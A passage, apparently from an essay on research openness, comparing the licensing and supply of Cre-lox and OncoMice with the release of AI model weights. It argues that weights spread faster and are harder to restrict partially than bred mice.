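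### Living mice and copied files

The legal terms and physical supply of Cre-lox mice changed together, because the Jackson Laboratory began distributing them. A better supply can increase research even when patents play no part. *More for the research dollar* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2010) describes a study of 108 cell lines, which are populations of cells kept alive for experiments. Within three years of their transfer to public collections, the number of papers linked to them had risen by more than 50%. Some of the Cre-lox effect may likewise have come from having a reliable supplier. OncoMice are a closer test of the legal terms alone, because the Jackson Laboratory already supplied them, but freer acknowledgement is more likely to have inflated their citations.

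Thousands of laboratories can download identical copies of a model's weights within a day of their being posted online, whereas mice have to be bred, so openness could spread a model much faster than it spread the mice. Easy copying also makes partial restrictions harder to maintain. DuPont could let academics use a mouse and still expect to notice if a drug company began breeding it on a large scale, but a company could run leaked weights on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. A developer that wants to earn money from companies therefore has more reason than DuPont did to withhold the weights from academics, even if their research wouldn't reduce its income.
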